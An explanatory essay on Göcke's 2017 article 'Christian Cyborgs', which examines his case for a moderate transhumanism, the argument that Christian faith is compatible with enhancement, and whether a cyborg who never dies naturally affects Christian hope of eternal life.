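# Benedikt Paul Göcke's "Christian Cyborgs: A Plea for a Moderate Transhumanism" (2017)

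## What is the article about, and what does it mean by moderate transhumanism?

"Christian Cyborgs: A Plea for a Moderate Transhumanism" is an article by the Catholic philosopher and theologian Benedikt Paul Göcke on whether Christians should support the use of technology to change human nature. It appeared in the July 2017 issue of *Faith and Philosophy* (pages 347 to 364), the journal of the Society of Christian Philosophers. Göcke works at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. In 2018 he published a companion article, "Moderate Transhumanism and Compassion". Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's *Designobjekt Mensch*, a German collection of essays on transhumanism that grew out of an April 2017 conference in Münster, came out the same year.

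Göcke first specifies the transhumanist thesis he will evaluate. He then asks whether anything in Christian faith contradicts it, and argues that on certain moral assumptions Christians should actively support a limited version. The article ends with a short case study of the cyborg, a human being with technical parts that partly replace or extend the body, and in particular of a cyborg who never dies a natural death (from ageing or disease). Judging by the pages that later writers cite, the definitions are on pages 350 to 352 and the theological evaluation has begun by page 355.

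### Transhumanism and the doctrines it touches

Transhumanism is the view that humans may, or should, use technology to overcome the present limits of their bodies and minds. The idea is older than the word, which Göcke and Meier-Hamidi trace to the biologist Julian Huxley's 1957 book *New Bottles for New Wine*. Blackford recounts in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that humans would extend their tools "into the actual structure of living matter" and might split into separate species. The first transhumanist newsgroups and societies date from the early 1990s, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. González López (2025), in *¿Es posible un transhumanismo cristiano?*, adopts Bostrom's definition, on which transhumanists hold that a radical improvement of the human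 condition is possible and desirable, above all through technologies that end ageing and raise mental, physical and emotional capacities. They also study the risks of those technologies.

Many writers define transhumanism partly by its goal. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, says the movement's ultimate goal is to become "posthuman", meaning a being whose capacities far exceed anything human. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, likewise counts the desirability of becoming posthuman among transhumanism's key premises. By that standard, a view that stays within human nature hardly counts as transhumanism, so Göcke has good reason to define his thesis before he judges it.

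An enhancement raises a human capacity above its normal level, whereas therapy restores a capacity reduced by illness or injury. Cataract surgery is therapy, but a lens that let a healthy eye read a newspaper across the street would be an enhancement. Blackford warns that the line is hard to draw and suggests that vaccinations and the contraceptive pill may be neither. Ageing is the hardest case to classify. A growing number of biomedical researchers class it as a disease, which would make any treatment for it therapy, however long the patient then lived. Most writers on enhancement still count a large extension of the lifespan as a standard example, and Blackford does too, with some reservations.

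According to the Christian doctrine of creation, the world and everyone in it owe their existence to God. Some believers take this as a reason to leave human nature alone, while others conclude the opposite. Peters (2024), for example, in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, uses the theologian Philip Hefner's phrase "created co-creator" for the idea that God made humans to be creative themselves. Humans also bear the image of God, according to the Bible, and Christians often base human dignity on this. González López stresses that the image belongs to the whole person, body and spirit, and that dignity therefore does not depend on performance. If that is right, an enhanced person has no more dignity than anyone else.

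Christians also hope for the resurrection, when God will raise the dead to eternal life. According to Eberl's *Enhancing the Imago Dei* (2022), they expect a risen body because they take embodiment, with its vulnerability and finitude, to be essential to human nature. Theologians place the resurrection under eschatology, the part of doctrine about the last things, which are death, judgement and eternal life. Soteriology, the doctrine of salvation, concerns what humans need saving from and who saves them. All of these doctrines involve some idea of what makes a being human. Neither philosophers nor theologians agree on whether this human nature is fixed or whether it sets moral limits.

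### Göcke's definition

Göcke defines the moderate agenda on page 352, in a passage that Peters quotes. He calls it "morally valuable" to use applied science to enhance "the human nature of individual subjects", both externally and internally, and permanently where possible. The purpose is to increase people's range of "human physical and mental capacities", measured on "an objective scale" of abilities "judged to be good for human subjects to have". He adds that no enhancement may conflict with "the character of human beings as free and autonomous moral agents".

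Göcke speaks of individuals, so the definition contains no programme for breeding a better species. He also writes "valuable", which is weaker than "obligatory". The scale means that a change is not an enhancement merely because someone wants it. Wanting horns does not show that horns would be an improvement. This separates Göcke from the transhumanists who defend morphological freedom, the right to remake one's own body and mind as one pleases. Still, "objective" is a little hard to reconcile with "judged to be good", since the definition does not say who judges. The condition about autonomy presumably excludes, for example, an implant that made its bearer kind by making unkindness impossible.

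None of this limits the size of an enhancement. The line between moderate and radical transhumanism depends mainly on the kind of change. On page 357, in another sentence that Peters quotes, Göcke finds no theological objection if people "quantitatively enhance features that belong to human nature". González López, citing page 351, reports the same contrast between quantitative and qualitative enhancement. A quantitative enhancement gives people more of what they already have, such as memory, stamina, mental sharpness or health. A qualitative one alters the basic human make-up. González López's examples are bodies rebuilt to fly or to breathe under water, and the transfer of a mind to a computer. Göcke and Meier-Hamidi draw the same distinction when they describe Göcke's German essay of 2018. They say that only radical transhumanism demands that humans exceed their biological limits through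 qualitative modifications, while the moderate thesis justifies only quantitative improvements of existing properties.

Moderate and radical transhumanism also differ in their moral conditions. González López portrays radical transhumanists (he calls them "strong") as accepting no real restriction beyond technical feasibility, while Göcke's moderate version includes autonomy as a limit.

It is unclear whether the phrase about biological limits sets a separate maximum for enhancement. If it does, a very large gain in memory would be radical simply because no human brain can hold so much. But the phrase may only describe what a qualitative change does. Moderate transhumanism would then allow quantitative gains of any size, because any amount of memory is still memory. The summary in *Designobjekt Mensch* fits this second reading better, since it names qualitative modification as the means of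 exceeding the limits and states no maximum for quantitative gains, but it does not settle the question.

### Agar's distinction, and three cases

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the same pair of words for a different distinction. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford quotes, Agar endorses moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which improves them to levels that "greatly exceed" what is now possible. In an earlier book, Agar uses as benchmarks the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Genetic modification that made someone as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate. Blackford considers a drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds a grey area, but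 a person who could run like a cheetah would clearly be radically enhanced.

Agar judges a change by how far it goes, and Göcke by what kind of change it is. These tests often agree, but they can lead to different conclusions.

| Case | Göcke's test (kind of change) | Agar's test (distance from the present human range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drug that improves a healthy person's recall by a fifth | Moderate | Moderate |
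| A drug that gives perfect recall of everything one has ever read | Moderate, unless biological limits are a separate ceiling | Radical |
| An artificial heart for a patient with heart failure | Therapy | Therapy |
| An artificial heart that gives a healthy runner more stamina | Moderate, with the same proviso | Moderate up to about the level of elite athletes, radical far above it |
| A body that does not age | Open to dispute | Radical |

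The heart patient with a pump in place of a failing organ is already a cyborg, though no surgeon has enhanced anything. We can therefore learn very little about how radical a proposal is from the word "cyborg" in Göcke's title, because the word describes what a body is made of, while both tests concern what a body can do.

In the runner example, turning the pump up far enough changes the enhancement from moderate to radical on Agar's view, even though the technology stays the same. On Göcke's test, if it has no upper limit, the enhancement remains moderate at any setting because stamina is a capacity that humans already have.

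### Can a deathless cyborg be moderate?

By Agar's definition, no. Suppose a body that does not age keeps for good a yearly risk of death of one in a thousand. Its owner would then live a thousand years on average, about eight times as long as Calment. Göcke's cyborg would do better still, because a being that knows no natural death is free of fatal disease as well and can die only by accident or violence. (For the same reason the word "immortal", which Göcke uses in his abstract, is a little too strong.)

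Repeating Agar's moderate enhancement might lead to the same result. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, points out that once a society has lived with a moderate enhancement for some time, the improved level becomes the new norm, and a further moderate step can start from there. If each generation lengthened the maximum lifespan by a fifth, starting from Calment's 122 years, the twelfth step would carry it past a thousand. Each step would be moderate for the people who took it, but the total would be radical by our standards. González López treats Brennan's "weak transhumanism" as a synonym for the moderate kind, which is misleading, since Brennan keeps the radical aim and changes only the way to reach it. Such steps would still only lengthen life, and people would still die naturally unless someone eventually removed ageing altogether.

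Whether ending ageing counts as a quantitative or a qualitative change on Göcke's test depends on how one describes ageing. Every human body repairs itself to some degree, so one can describe a body that does not age as one whose repair keeps pace with the damage. The change then extends an existing capacity and is quantitative. But if finitude is essential to human nature, as Eberl says Christians believe, ending ageing removes a defining feature and is clearly qualitative. Philosophers with no theological stake have made a similar claim. Blackford reports an exchange in which Niko Kolodny considers a version of Samuel Scheffler's view of mortality, that no life that went on forever would be a human life, and asks why we should not prefer the eternal life to the human one.

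González López's summary is some evidence against calling the deathless cyborg moderate. He lists the defeat of ageing, disease and death among the aims of radical transhumanism and cites page 351 of Göcke's paper, but he also cites two other authors, so the classification may not be Göcke's. On balance, the deathless cyborg is best read as a limiting case. It counts as moderate only if moderate transhumanism sets no upper limit on enhancement and mortality is not part of what makes us human, and many Christians would reject the second condition. The case study is still useful if the cyborg is not moderate, because if even a cyborg who never dies naturally leaves Christian hope unchanged, a better memory would hardly affect it.

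### Three claims of different strength

Göcke's abstract contains three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. The first is that Christians "can in principle fully endorse the transhumanist agenda", because nothing in Christian faith contradicts it. A single article of faith that ruled the agenda out would refute this claim. But the claim is only about consistency, so it does not imply that Christians have a duty to pursue the agenda.

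The claim that Christians "should endorse a moderate enhancement of human nature" is stronger than the claim that enhancement is permissible, but it covers only moderate enhancement and depends on "certain plausible moral assumptions". Someone who rejects those assumptions can still agree that enhancement is permissible.

Göcke's remaining claim is that cyborgs who know no natural death would have "no impact on the Christian hope of immortality in the presence of God". This claim is about how such cyborgs relate to that hope, and it could be true even if they were impossible or wrong to make. Mørch (2026), in *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*, summarises the underlying view as being that transhumanist goals do not replace eschatological hope.

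The word "fully" makes Göcke's consistency claim very bold if the transhumanist agenda includes the posthuman goal that Porter and Sorgner describe. That reading also fits badly with Peters's report that, for Göcke, Christians must stop short of replacing the human with the posthuman. It is more likely that "the transhumanist agenda" already means the moderate one. On page 352, Göcke starts with "the moderate transhumanist agenda" and in the next sentence simply writes "Transhumanism", and his verdict on page 357 applies expressly "in the context of moderate transhumanism". On this narrower reading, Christians may endorse all of a limited programme. If the deathless cyborg is not moderate, neither the permission nor the recommendation extends to it, and Göcke's claim that it leaves Christian hope untouched needs a separate argument.

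## Why does Göcke think Christians may, and should, enhance human nature?

Göcke argues that Christians may endorse moderate transhumanism because it does not conflict with their faith. Since the absence of conflict does not show that they should endorse it, he adds a positive reason, which he takes from ethics rather than doctrine.

### The compatibility argument

According to González López, Göcke sets out three levels of assessment on page 355. Christians should reject any proposal that contradicts an essential element of the faith, such as the dignity of a person who bears God's image or the belief that salvation comes through Christ. They should then ask whether its ends and means fit the doctrine of creation and the human vocation, which is communion with God and with other people. They should also check it against Christian moral principles, including love, justice and the common good.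 Combined with the abstract, these tests give roughly the following argument:

1. If nothing in Christian faith contradicts a proposal, Christians may in principle endorse it. (From the abstract.)
2. A proposal contradicts Christian faith only if it fails at one of the three levels. (Reconstruction.)
3. Moderate enhancement contradicts no essential doctrine. (Reconstruction.)
4. Moderate enhancement fits the doctrine of creation and the human vocation. (Reconstruction.)
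5. Moderate enhancement conflicts with no Christian moral principle. (Reconstruction.)
6. So nothing in Christian faith contradicts moderate enhancement. (From the abstract, on the narrower reading of "the transhumanist agenda".)
7. So Christians may in principle endorse it. (From the abstract, on the same reading.)

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the first five premises.

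Premise 3 rests first on Göcke's view of the image of God. González López reports that Göcke (pp. 361–362) defines human identity by a relation to God as his creature, not by capacities, so enhancement leaves the image unchanged. Theologians who locate the image in the intellect, as Thomas Aquinas did in the thirteenth century, cannot draw this conclusion so easily, because a stronger intellect would affect the image itself. But on Göcke's view, a person whom surgeons had rebuilt to breathe under water would presumably still bear the image. The doctrine would then protect everyone's dignity but give Christians no reason to prefer moderate enhancement to radical enhancement, so Göcke needs another argument for that limit.

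The other essential doctrine is salvation. Mørch reports that Göcke considers transhumanist aspirations irrelevant to Christian faith. If so, they cannot compete with what Christ does, just as a drug that sharpens attention does not forgive sins. Peters, who largely endorses Göcke's proposal, also insists that technology cannot save. Transhumanists would contradict the doctrine if they offered technology as a means of salvation, but Göcke's definition of the moderate agenda does not include this. Mørch replies that transhumanism always comes with a story about salvation. If that is right, premise 3 is false.

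The best evidence for premise 4 is Göcke's verdict on page 357 about quantitative enhancement. He limits it to features of human nature "thus understood", so it depends on his own account of human nature. He probably reasons, roughly, that God gave humans memory and reason, that these are good, and that having more of them does not oppose God's purpose in giving them. It may even serve that purpose, since a person who listens and remembers well is better at living with others. But more is not always better, since someone who could never forget an insult might find it harder to forgive. To support premise 4, Göcke's objective scale has to measure what a capacity adds to a good human life, not just how much of the capacity a person has.

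Premise 5 is the hardest to accept without qualification. Suppose a memory treatment costs $200,000 and employers start to expect workers to have it. The treatment satisfies Göcke's definition because each buyer gains a real ability and remains a free moral agent, but people who cannot pay for it lose their jobs. The definition does not require fair distribution, although the test of Christian moral principles does include justice. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for enhancement as such, but false of some ways of introducing it. The words "in principle" in the abstract allow for such cases, but they also make the permission rather general.

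### From "may" to "should"

If transhumanist aims are irrelevant to Christian faith, then faith can hardly be what gives Christians a duty to pursue them. The duty has to come from the "plausible moral assumptions" that Göcke mentions in his abstract but does not name there. His definition on page 352 contains three likely candidates, and the conclusion needs one more:

- Some physical and mental capacities are objectively good for humans to have.
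- It is morally valuable to raise people's capacities on that scale.
- No enhancement may conflict with people's character as free and autonomous moral agents.
- People should support what is morally valuable unless something forbids or outweighs it. (Reconstruction.)

An atheist could accept all four. Christians might also find a motive of their own in love of neighbour, as the word "compassion" in the title of Göcke's companion article suggests.

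Without the objective scale, an enhancement is just a change that somebody wants. Christians could still tolerate it, as they tolerate other people's tastes, but would have no reason to promote it. Even with the scale, the argument works badly for advantages that depend on comparison, such as being tall enough to see over a crowd, because nobody would see better if everyone grew ten centimetres taller.

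Göcke's assumption that raising people on the scale has moral value seems his most vulnerable. Someone could accept the scale and deny this, because "good for human subjects to have" describes what benefits a person, and not every benefit is a moral matter. Most of us would benefit from speaking another language, yet our neighbours do nothing wrong if they fail to teach us one. On this view, enhancement would be a sensible private project, like learning the piano. The assumption is much stronger where lacking a capacity causes suffering, but in many of those cases the remedy would be therapy rather than enhancement.

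Without the condition about autonomy, the argument would support more enhancement, perhaps including the implant that makes unkindness impossible. Most Christians would object that God wants people to love him and one another freely. The implant would fail Göcke's test of fit with the human vocation, and premise 4 of the compatibility argument would no longer hold for everything on the agenda.

Finally, if we reject the principle that people should support what is valuable, Christians have some reason to favour enhancement but no duty to do so. Even if we accept it, other goods may outweigh enhancement. A church that can pay for either malaria treatment or better memories for healthy people should surely choose the malaria treatment. The conclusion is most defensible if "endorse" means approving of moderate enhancement and supporting it where nothing more urgent competes. It does not follow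 that any particular Christian has to undergo it.

### Is enhancement playing God?

*The theological ethics of human enhancement* points out that both critics and advocates of enhancement use the phrase "playing God". The phrase alone therefore does not identify an objection. It may mean that people usurp God's role, meddle with something they do not understand, or act from pride.

Göcke's account of human identity suggests a reply to the charge of usurping God's role, though this is a reconstruction. However much memory or stamina people acquire, they remain creatures who depend on God, and moderate transhumanism does not deny this. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that enhanced humans would become gods, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that God has reserved certain decisions for himself, such as how strong a human body should be. People could overstep their authority by making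 those decisions even though they remain creatures. To answer this objection, Göcke would need to show that God has left such decisions to us. Hefner's idea of the created co-creator, which Peters adopts, would help here, because it makes human invention part of what God intended.

Göcke's reply does not address the worry about ignorance. Someone can remain a creature, respect everyone's autonomy and still cause a disaster by altering a gene whose other effects nobody has discovered. Göcke's preference for permanent enhancements, where they are possible, makes this worse, since a patient can stop taking a drug but may be unable to undo a permanent change. Atheists have the same reason to worry, and theological argument cannot replace trials and evidence about each technique in answering it.

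Pride concerns the attitude behind an act. A surgeon might take a drug for steadier hands to save more patients, or to feel superior to her colleagues. Göcke's point about creatures shows that people can enhance themselves without a false belief about their place in the world, but it doesn't show that nobody will enhance themselves out of pride. Peters, who accuses transhumanists of "Promethean hubris" because they overestimate what technology can do, recommends gratitude to God for human creativity as a remedy, which is advice about how to pursue enhancement rather than a reason to abandon it.

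The political philosopher Michael Sandel tries to state the charge of pride without relying on religion. He objects to "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature, including human nature", and fears that parents who design their children will lose their openness to "the unbidden", whatever comes without our choice. Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. Mastery is control over things outside our will, and people who use it to produce something good accept a standard of value that they did not invent. Wilfulness is the rejection of every such limit, and Kahane's example is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Kahane also argues that banning a technology to preserve chance is itself a way of taking control, so Sandel's objection is close to self-defeating.

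Göcke's objective scale also gives him a partial answer to the charge of pride, if he borrows Kahane's distinction between mastery and wilfulness. The scale requires people to aim at capacities that are good whether or not anyone wants them, which is a form of mastery. A defender of morphological freedom is closer to wilfulness.

The rest of Kahane's argument is less useful to a Christian. Kahane points out that if God exists, nothing is unbidden in an absolute sense, because some agent is ultimately responsible for everything that happens. The Moravian Church, for example, once used lots to decide whether some couples should marry, believing that the result expressed God's will. Kahane allows that humility before God's will might be a virtue if God exists, and that trespassing on God's ground would perhaps be wrong if there were a cosmic hierarchy. He sets these worries aside because he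 denies that such a hierarchy exists, but Göcke cannot do that. For a Christian, Kahane shows that control is not sinful in itself but leaves open whether God forbids particular uses of it.

The argument that we should leave a child's genes alone because God chose them would count equally against treating an inherited form of blindness, which most Christians are glad doctors can do. If curing blindness does not defy God's will, a general appeal to God's will cannot show that improving normal sight does. A believer who accepts therapy but opposes enhancement needs a relevant difference between the two, and the usual suggestion is that therapy restores human nature while enhancement violates it.

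### Does enhancement violate human nature?

Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, notes that some opponents of transhumanism appeal to an obligation to preserve human nature, and asks how we can know what the human essence is. This question is awkward for both Göcke and his opponents, because they need to know what human nature includes before they can say whether an enhancement violates it, as his opponents claim, or merely increases what is already there, as he claims.

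"Human nature" can simply describe what humans are usually like. In that sense every successful enhancement changes human nature a little, but so do better food and schooling. In many countries people are several centimetres taller than their great-grandparents were, and nobody thinks this is wrong. Göcke can accept such changes without further argument, since we cannot infer what humans ought to be from what the average human is like. Kahane makes a similar point about evolution, which favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, whether or not it is good.

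"Human nature" can also mean the properties without which a being would not be human. Göcke responds to this version of the objection by restricting enhancement to quantitative changes. If reason is essential to being human, someone who reasons better still has it. This reply works well for memory, attention or stamina, but it fails if a limit is itself essential. In *Enhancing the Imago Dei*, Eberl takes vulnerability to be such a limit, and a large enough increase in strength or health might remove it.

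A different problem is whether the person survives the change. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* discusses proposals to keep a person's mental life going without any of the body's organic parts. It argues that we are human animals and that no animal can become inorganic, so the procedure would eliminate us rather than enhance us. Suppose engineers replaced all of a patient's organic parts with inorganic ones, and the result could remember, reason and run a little better. Judged by capacities alone, the change would look quantitative, but if we are animals, the patient would be dead. Göcke could exclude this case as a qualitative change, but he would then have to compare what a person is made of as well as what a person can do. The objection does not apply to more modest devices such as an artificial heart, because someone who has one is still an animal.

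Human nature may also be a moral standard for how humans ought to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* distinguishes belonging to a biological species from being human in an ethical sense, for example as a subject with rights and duties. Göcke's condition about free moral agency protects humanity in that ethical sense. But the Catholic natural law tradition goes further, holding that reason can discover what is right by considering the purposes of human life and human powers. Kahane finds the idea that nature dictates how we should live implausible without God. Christians already believe in God, so Göcke needs his own answer to natural law.

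Göcke's objective scale provides only part of a reply to those who treat human nature as a norm. Anyone who says that certain abilities are good for human subjects to have is already using human nature as a standard. If the human mind exists to know the truth, a drug that helps people understand more of it serves the mind's purpose, so natural law might support some enhancements. A defender of natural law could still object to the means, for instance if surgeons cut out a runner's healthy heart to install a stronger pump. Göcke's distinction between quantitative and qualitative enhancement does not settle that disagreement, because it concerns the result of the operation, while the objection concerns what the surgeons do to a healthy body.

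### Does consistency amount to permission?

According to Premise 1, Christians may pursue moderate enhancement if it does not contradict Christian faith. Suppose first that "Christian faith" means the creeds alone. The Nicene Creed, which most churches accept, does not mention enhancement, so it is easy to show that moderate enhancement is consistent with it. But the creed does not mention blackmail either, and no one infers that Christians may blackmail their neighbours. Consistency with the creeds therefore shows very little about what Christians may do.

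Some theologians would deny that one can separate creed from morals in this way. As The New Atlantis' *Biotech Enhancement and the History of Redemption* explains, the Swiss theologian Karl Barth organised his ethics around God's acts of creation, reconciliation and redemption. On this approach, believing that God created us already gives us some guidance on how to treat what he created. The article applies Barth's structure to enhancement, and describes the perfection that God has promised as real enhancement, which fulfils created humanity without obliterating it. In that picture, humans can become more than they are now, but God brings the change about. Whether we may attempt a small part of it ourselves remains open.

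Göcke's own test includes moral principles, so he avoids the problem about blackmail, but it is hard to say how much moral teaching the test should include. If Christian faith includes only broad principles such as love and justice, his argument succeeds for any enhancement that people can develop and share fairly. Many Protestants could accept it on those terms. Catholics usually also include natural law and the church's moral teaching, which makes premise 1 more convincing but premise 5 harder to defend. González López, drawing on Eberl and a 2008 Vatican document, reports that recent church teaching accepts genetic intervention for therapy and absolutely rejects it for any other purpose. A Catholic who counts that teaching as part of the faith could accept a memory drug but not a genetic change with the same effect. Göcke's definition covers applied science in general and does not exclude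 genetics, so this Catholic could not endorse the whole moderate agenda.

Göcke, who is Catholic, could answer that a Vatican document of this kind is not dogma and that the church may revise it. That may be right, but he would then have to show that the teaching is mistaken, and showing that enhancement is consistent with the creeds would not be enough.

Premise 1 treats whatever the faith does not forbid as allowed, which puts the burden of proof on those who object to an enhancement. That seems reasonable for a pill that people can stop taking, but a cautious believer may want a positive reason before allowing a permanent change to the body. Göcke's moral assumptions could supply one. His argument that Christians may endorse such changes would then partly depend on his argument that they should, and someone who rejected the moral assumptions would have less reason to accept that the changes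 are allowed.

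## Would a cyborg who never dies naturally still need the Christian hope of eternal life?

Göcke claims that deathless Christian cyborgs would have "no impact" on Christian hope. This claim and Mørch's summary of his reasoning suggest the following argument, though its middle step is a reconstruction. Christians hope to live for ever with God. An ageless body cannot bring anyone into God's presence or stop God from bringing them there. The cyborgs therefore have the same thing to hope for as everyone else.

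### How long would the cyborg live?

The cyborg can still die from accidents or violence, and as Bjork notes in *Will Transhumanism Solve Death?* (2020), medicine has no solution for most deaths of either kind.

At the earlier constant yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which gave an average life of about 1,000 years, a cyborg of 900 is as likely to survive the next year as one of 30. The chance of surviving *n* years is therefore 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 37% for 1,000 years and 0.0045%, or roughly 1 in 22,000, for 10,000 years. This calculation is an illustration, not Göcke's own. If the risk stays constant, however small, the cyborg will almost surely die eventually.

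This depends on the risk staying constant. If engineers could halve it every century without limit, the risks of all future centuries would add up to only about 0.2, and some 82% of cyborgs would never have a fatal accident. But they would still need somewhere to live, and their bodies could not outlast the matter they are made of. When a student asked how someone who never died would enter heaven, Craig (2013) replied in *Transhumans, Immortality, and Zombies* that transhumanists are merely postponing the problem, because the stars will burn out and, some 10^37 years after the Big Bang, even protons may have decayed.

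The cyborg is still mortal and will need the hope of resurrection for the same reason as everyone else, only later. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks technology could make that hope redundant by abolishing death. But it would be a weak basis for Göcke's conclusion, because the conclusion would depend on accident rates and cosmology. A better argument would also apply to a cyborg who lived forever.

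### Endless life and eternal life

Christians use the phrase "eternal life" to mean life in communion with God. Bjork quotes the Gospel of John, where Jesus says that eternal life is to know God and the one whom God has sent. On this view, eternal life can begin before death, and someone who lived endlessly without God would not have it.

In the Bible, Jesus raised Lazarus from the dead, and Lazarus presumably died again later. Christians do not think those extra years gave him what the resurrection will give him, and it is hard to see why a thousand extra years, or a million, would be different in kind. Even among transhumanists, not everyone wants to live forever. In a survey Bjork cites, 76.2% wanted immortality, while 8.1% said they did not because they expected to be bored.

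Some theologians think that endless life without reconciliation to God would be worse than death. In Genesis, God expels Adam and Eve from Eden so that they cannot eat from the tree of life and live forever. Bjork sees some mercy in this punishment, because immortality while estranged from God "would literally be Hell". Peters likewise calls the immortality that transhumanists seek "unredeemed", since it would make humanity's fallen state permanent. Both are writing about the transhumanist movement, whereas Göcke's cyborgs are Christians. But Christians also do wrong, and a cyborg who betrayed her brother would still need forgiveness centuries later, which repairs to her body could not provide.

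Sławkowski-Rode (2023) similarly argues in *Transhumanism, Immortality, and Transcendence* that everlasting existence is not an adequate alternative to religious hope in an afterlife, because transhumanists misrepresent what that hope is. In Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's summary of his essay in *Designobjekt Mensch*, Ron Cole-Turner holds that transhumanists want to prolong and improve the present self, while Christians traditionally hope to let go of the earthly self and become new. If so, the cyborg's longer life is not what Christians hope for.

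A deathless body would not keep anyone out of God's presence. Paul did not think that people had to die to get to heaven, though Christians often speak as if they did. He told the Corinthians that not everyone would die, and that God would transform those still alive when Christ returned. Craig answers the student's question on this basis, saying that Christ will take any transhumans along with the humans. The tradition already has a place for believers who never die, and a cyborg who survived until Christ's return would be one of them. This seems to be the best argument for Göcke's conclusion, and it doesn't require any new doctrine.

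However, a very long life might delay what the cyborg hopes for without changing it. The Catholic Church, to which Göcke belongs, teaches that the souls of the just can see God before the general resurrection, after any purification they need. On this view, a cyborg who lives for a thousand years would normally wait much longer for that vision than someone with an ordinary lifespan. The apostle Paul wrote that he would rather depart and be with Christ, but that he would stay because others needed him, and a cyborg could take the same attitude. If "no impact" is meant to cover this delay, it is too strong.

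### Mørch's objection

Michael Agerbo Mørch, who teaches ethics and philosophy of religion in Aarhus, replied to Göcke in *Theology and Science* (volume 24, 2026, pages 97 to 108). He disputes the claim, which he attributes to Göcke, that transhumanist aspirations are irrelevant to Christian faith. Mørch argues that transhumanism inherently includes its own narratives about salvation and the last things, so its claims directly concern theology and, in his view, conflict with Christian beliefs. He also calls Göcke's framework dualistic because it separates creation from eschatology.

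Two articles that Mørch published in Danish the same year give examples of such a narrative, although neither is directed at Göcke. One concerns the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the fifth, which he expects to begin around 2045, humans merge with artificial intelligence and overcome their biological limits. He also thinks people will finally defeat death by transferring their minds to computers. Mørch (2026), in *Når vi forbindes med kunstig intelligens, bliver alting godt* ("When we are connected with artificial intelligence, everything turns out well"), calls this a substitute religion. He says its god depends on the world and so far exists only as a possibility.

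The other article is about the philosopher Steve Fuller, who hopes that enhancement will bring humanity closer to divinity. Fuller counts Pelagianism and Arianism, which the early church condemned as heresies, among the forerunners of transhumanism. In *Man's final conquest*, Mørch (2026) grants that transhumanism has no dogmas but argues that it has a metaphysics in which humans have no fixed biological essence and their values could have been quite different.

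These examples show that some leading transhumanists tell a story of salvation, but not that everyone who favours enhancement must accept one. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász argue more generally for treating transhumanism as a religion. They follow the psychologist William James in understanding religion as a set of experiences that define and shape a person's identity. That definition is so broad that a devoted mountaineer might satisfy it. It gives Mørch some support on how committed transhumanists experience their movement, but little on whether a Christian who wants a better memory has joined a rival faith.

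### Two accounts of salvation

If we take transhumanism as a story of salvation, it differs from the Christian one in where salvation takes place. Christians look for a transcendent salvation, a transformed life beyond the present world, while transhumanist salvation is immanent and consists in a longer and better life here.

The Christian hope is also communal. The New Testament describes it as a banquet, a city and a single body with many members, and the theologian Jürgen Moltmann holds that nobody receives eternal life alone. This hope includes people who died young or in slavery long ago. Transhumanists mainly offer benefits to individuals, and only to those alive when the technology arrives. Micah Redding, the director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues that technology will fulfil the biblical promise of resurrection, but Bjork asks how physical immortality would help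 anyone who had died before its invention.

Finally, Christians trust God for salvation and receive it as a gift, whereas transhumanists trust science and technology to achieve it. If salvation consists in God and human beings loving one another, no device, however powerful, could produce it, because nobody can force another to love.

Mørch can use all of these differences to show that the two accounts compete. But Göcke can use them too, since the more the two kinds of salvation differ, the less likely it is that one could replace the other. A Christian cyborg can have a titanium hip without accepting Kurzweil's epochs, and she can still expect salvation beyond this world, hope for it together with the dead, and trust God to bring it about.

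The communal side of the Christian hope creates a difficulty for the cyborg. If eight billion people lived for a thousand years on average, a stable population would allow only about eight million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. The cyborgs would take up room that other people might have had. This is a serious moral objection to ending natural death for everyone, and it belongs with the tests of love and justice in the compatibility argument. It does not show that the cyborgs' existence would change what Christians hope for.

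### What could Göcke answer?

Göcke does not appear to have replied to Mørch in print. The most natural answer is that one can accept a technology without accepting the movement's story of salvation. A patient can use a pacemaker without sharing its manufacturer's views about the future of the universe. Göcke also mentions capacities and autonomy, but not salvation, when he defines the moderate agenda.

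Göcke certainly knew the story, since in their 2018 introduction he and Meier-Hamidi listed transhumanism's promises of salvation, including an eternal existence as a perfected cyborg, and noted that some transhumanists use explicitly religious language. They also distinguished a moderate thesis from a radical one. The introduction appeared eight years before Mørch's article, so it is not a reply, but it suggests that Göcke thinks the thesis he defends can be separated from these promises. González López similarly accepts restorative therapies and inclusive technologies but counts the replacement of grace by technology among the risks.

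Mørch could respond that Göcke's moderate version is no longer transhumanism. *Man's final conquest* describes transhumanism as an ideology that presupposes that humans have no biological essence and that technology can radically remake them. Göcke's version hardly fits this description, since it keeps human nature and improves its existing features. To that extent, the dispute is about the word. Göcke may be right about enhancement and Mørch about transhumanism, in which case Göcke's main mistake is calling his position "transhumanism".

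The charge of dualism is substantive and partly right. Many Christians believe that God will transform this creation rather than discard it. If so, what people do to their bodies now can hardly be irrelevant to the last things. Mørch's summary attributes two claims to Göcke, that transhumanist goals do not replace Christian hope and that they are irrelevant to Christian faith. The case study requires only the first, so Göcke can drop the second. Christians think that feeding the hungry matters to the kingdom of God, but they don't think that a good harvest replaces it. Göcke could say the same of a longer life. He would then need to explain how enhancement relates to the new creation, and Mørch is right to ask for that explanation.

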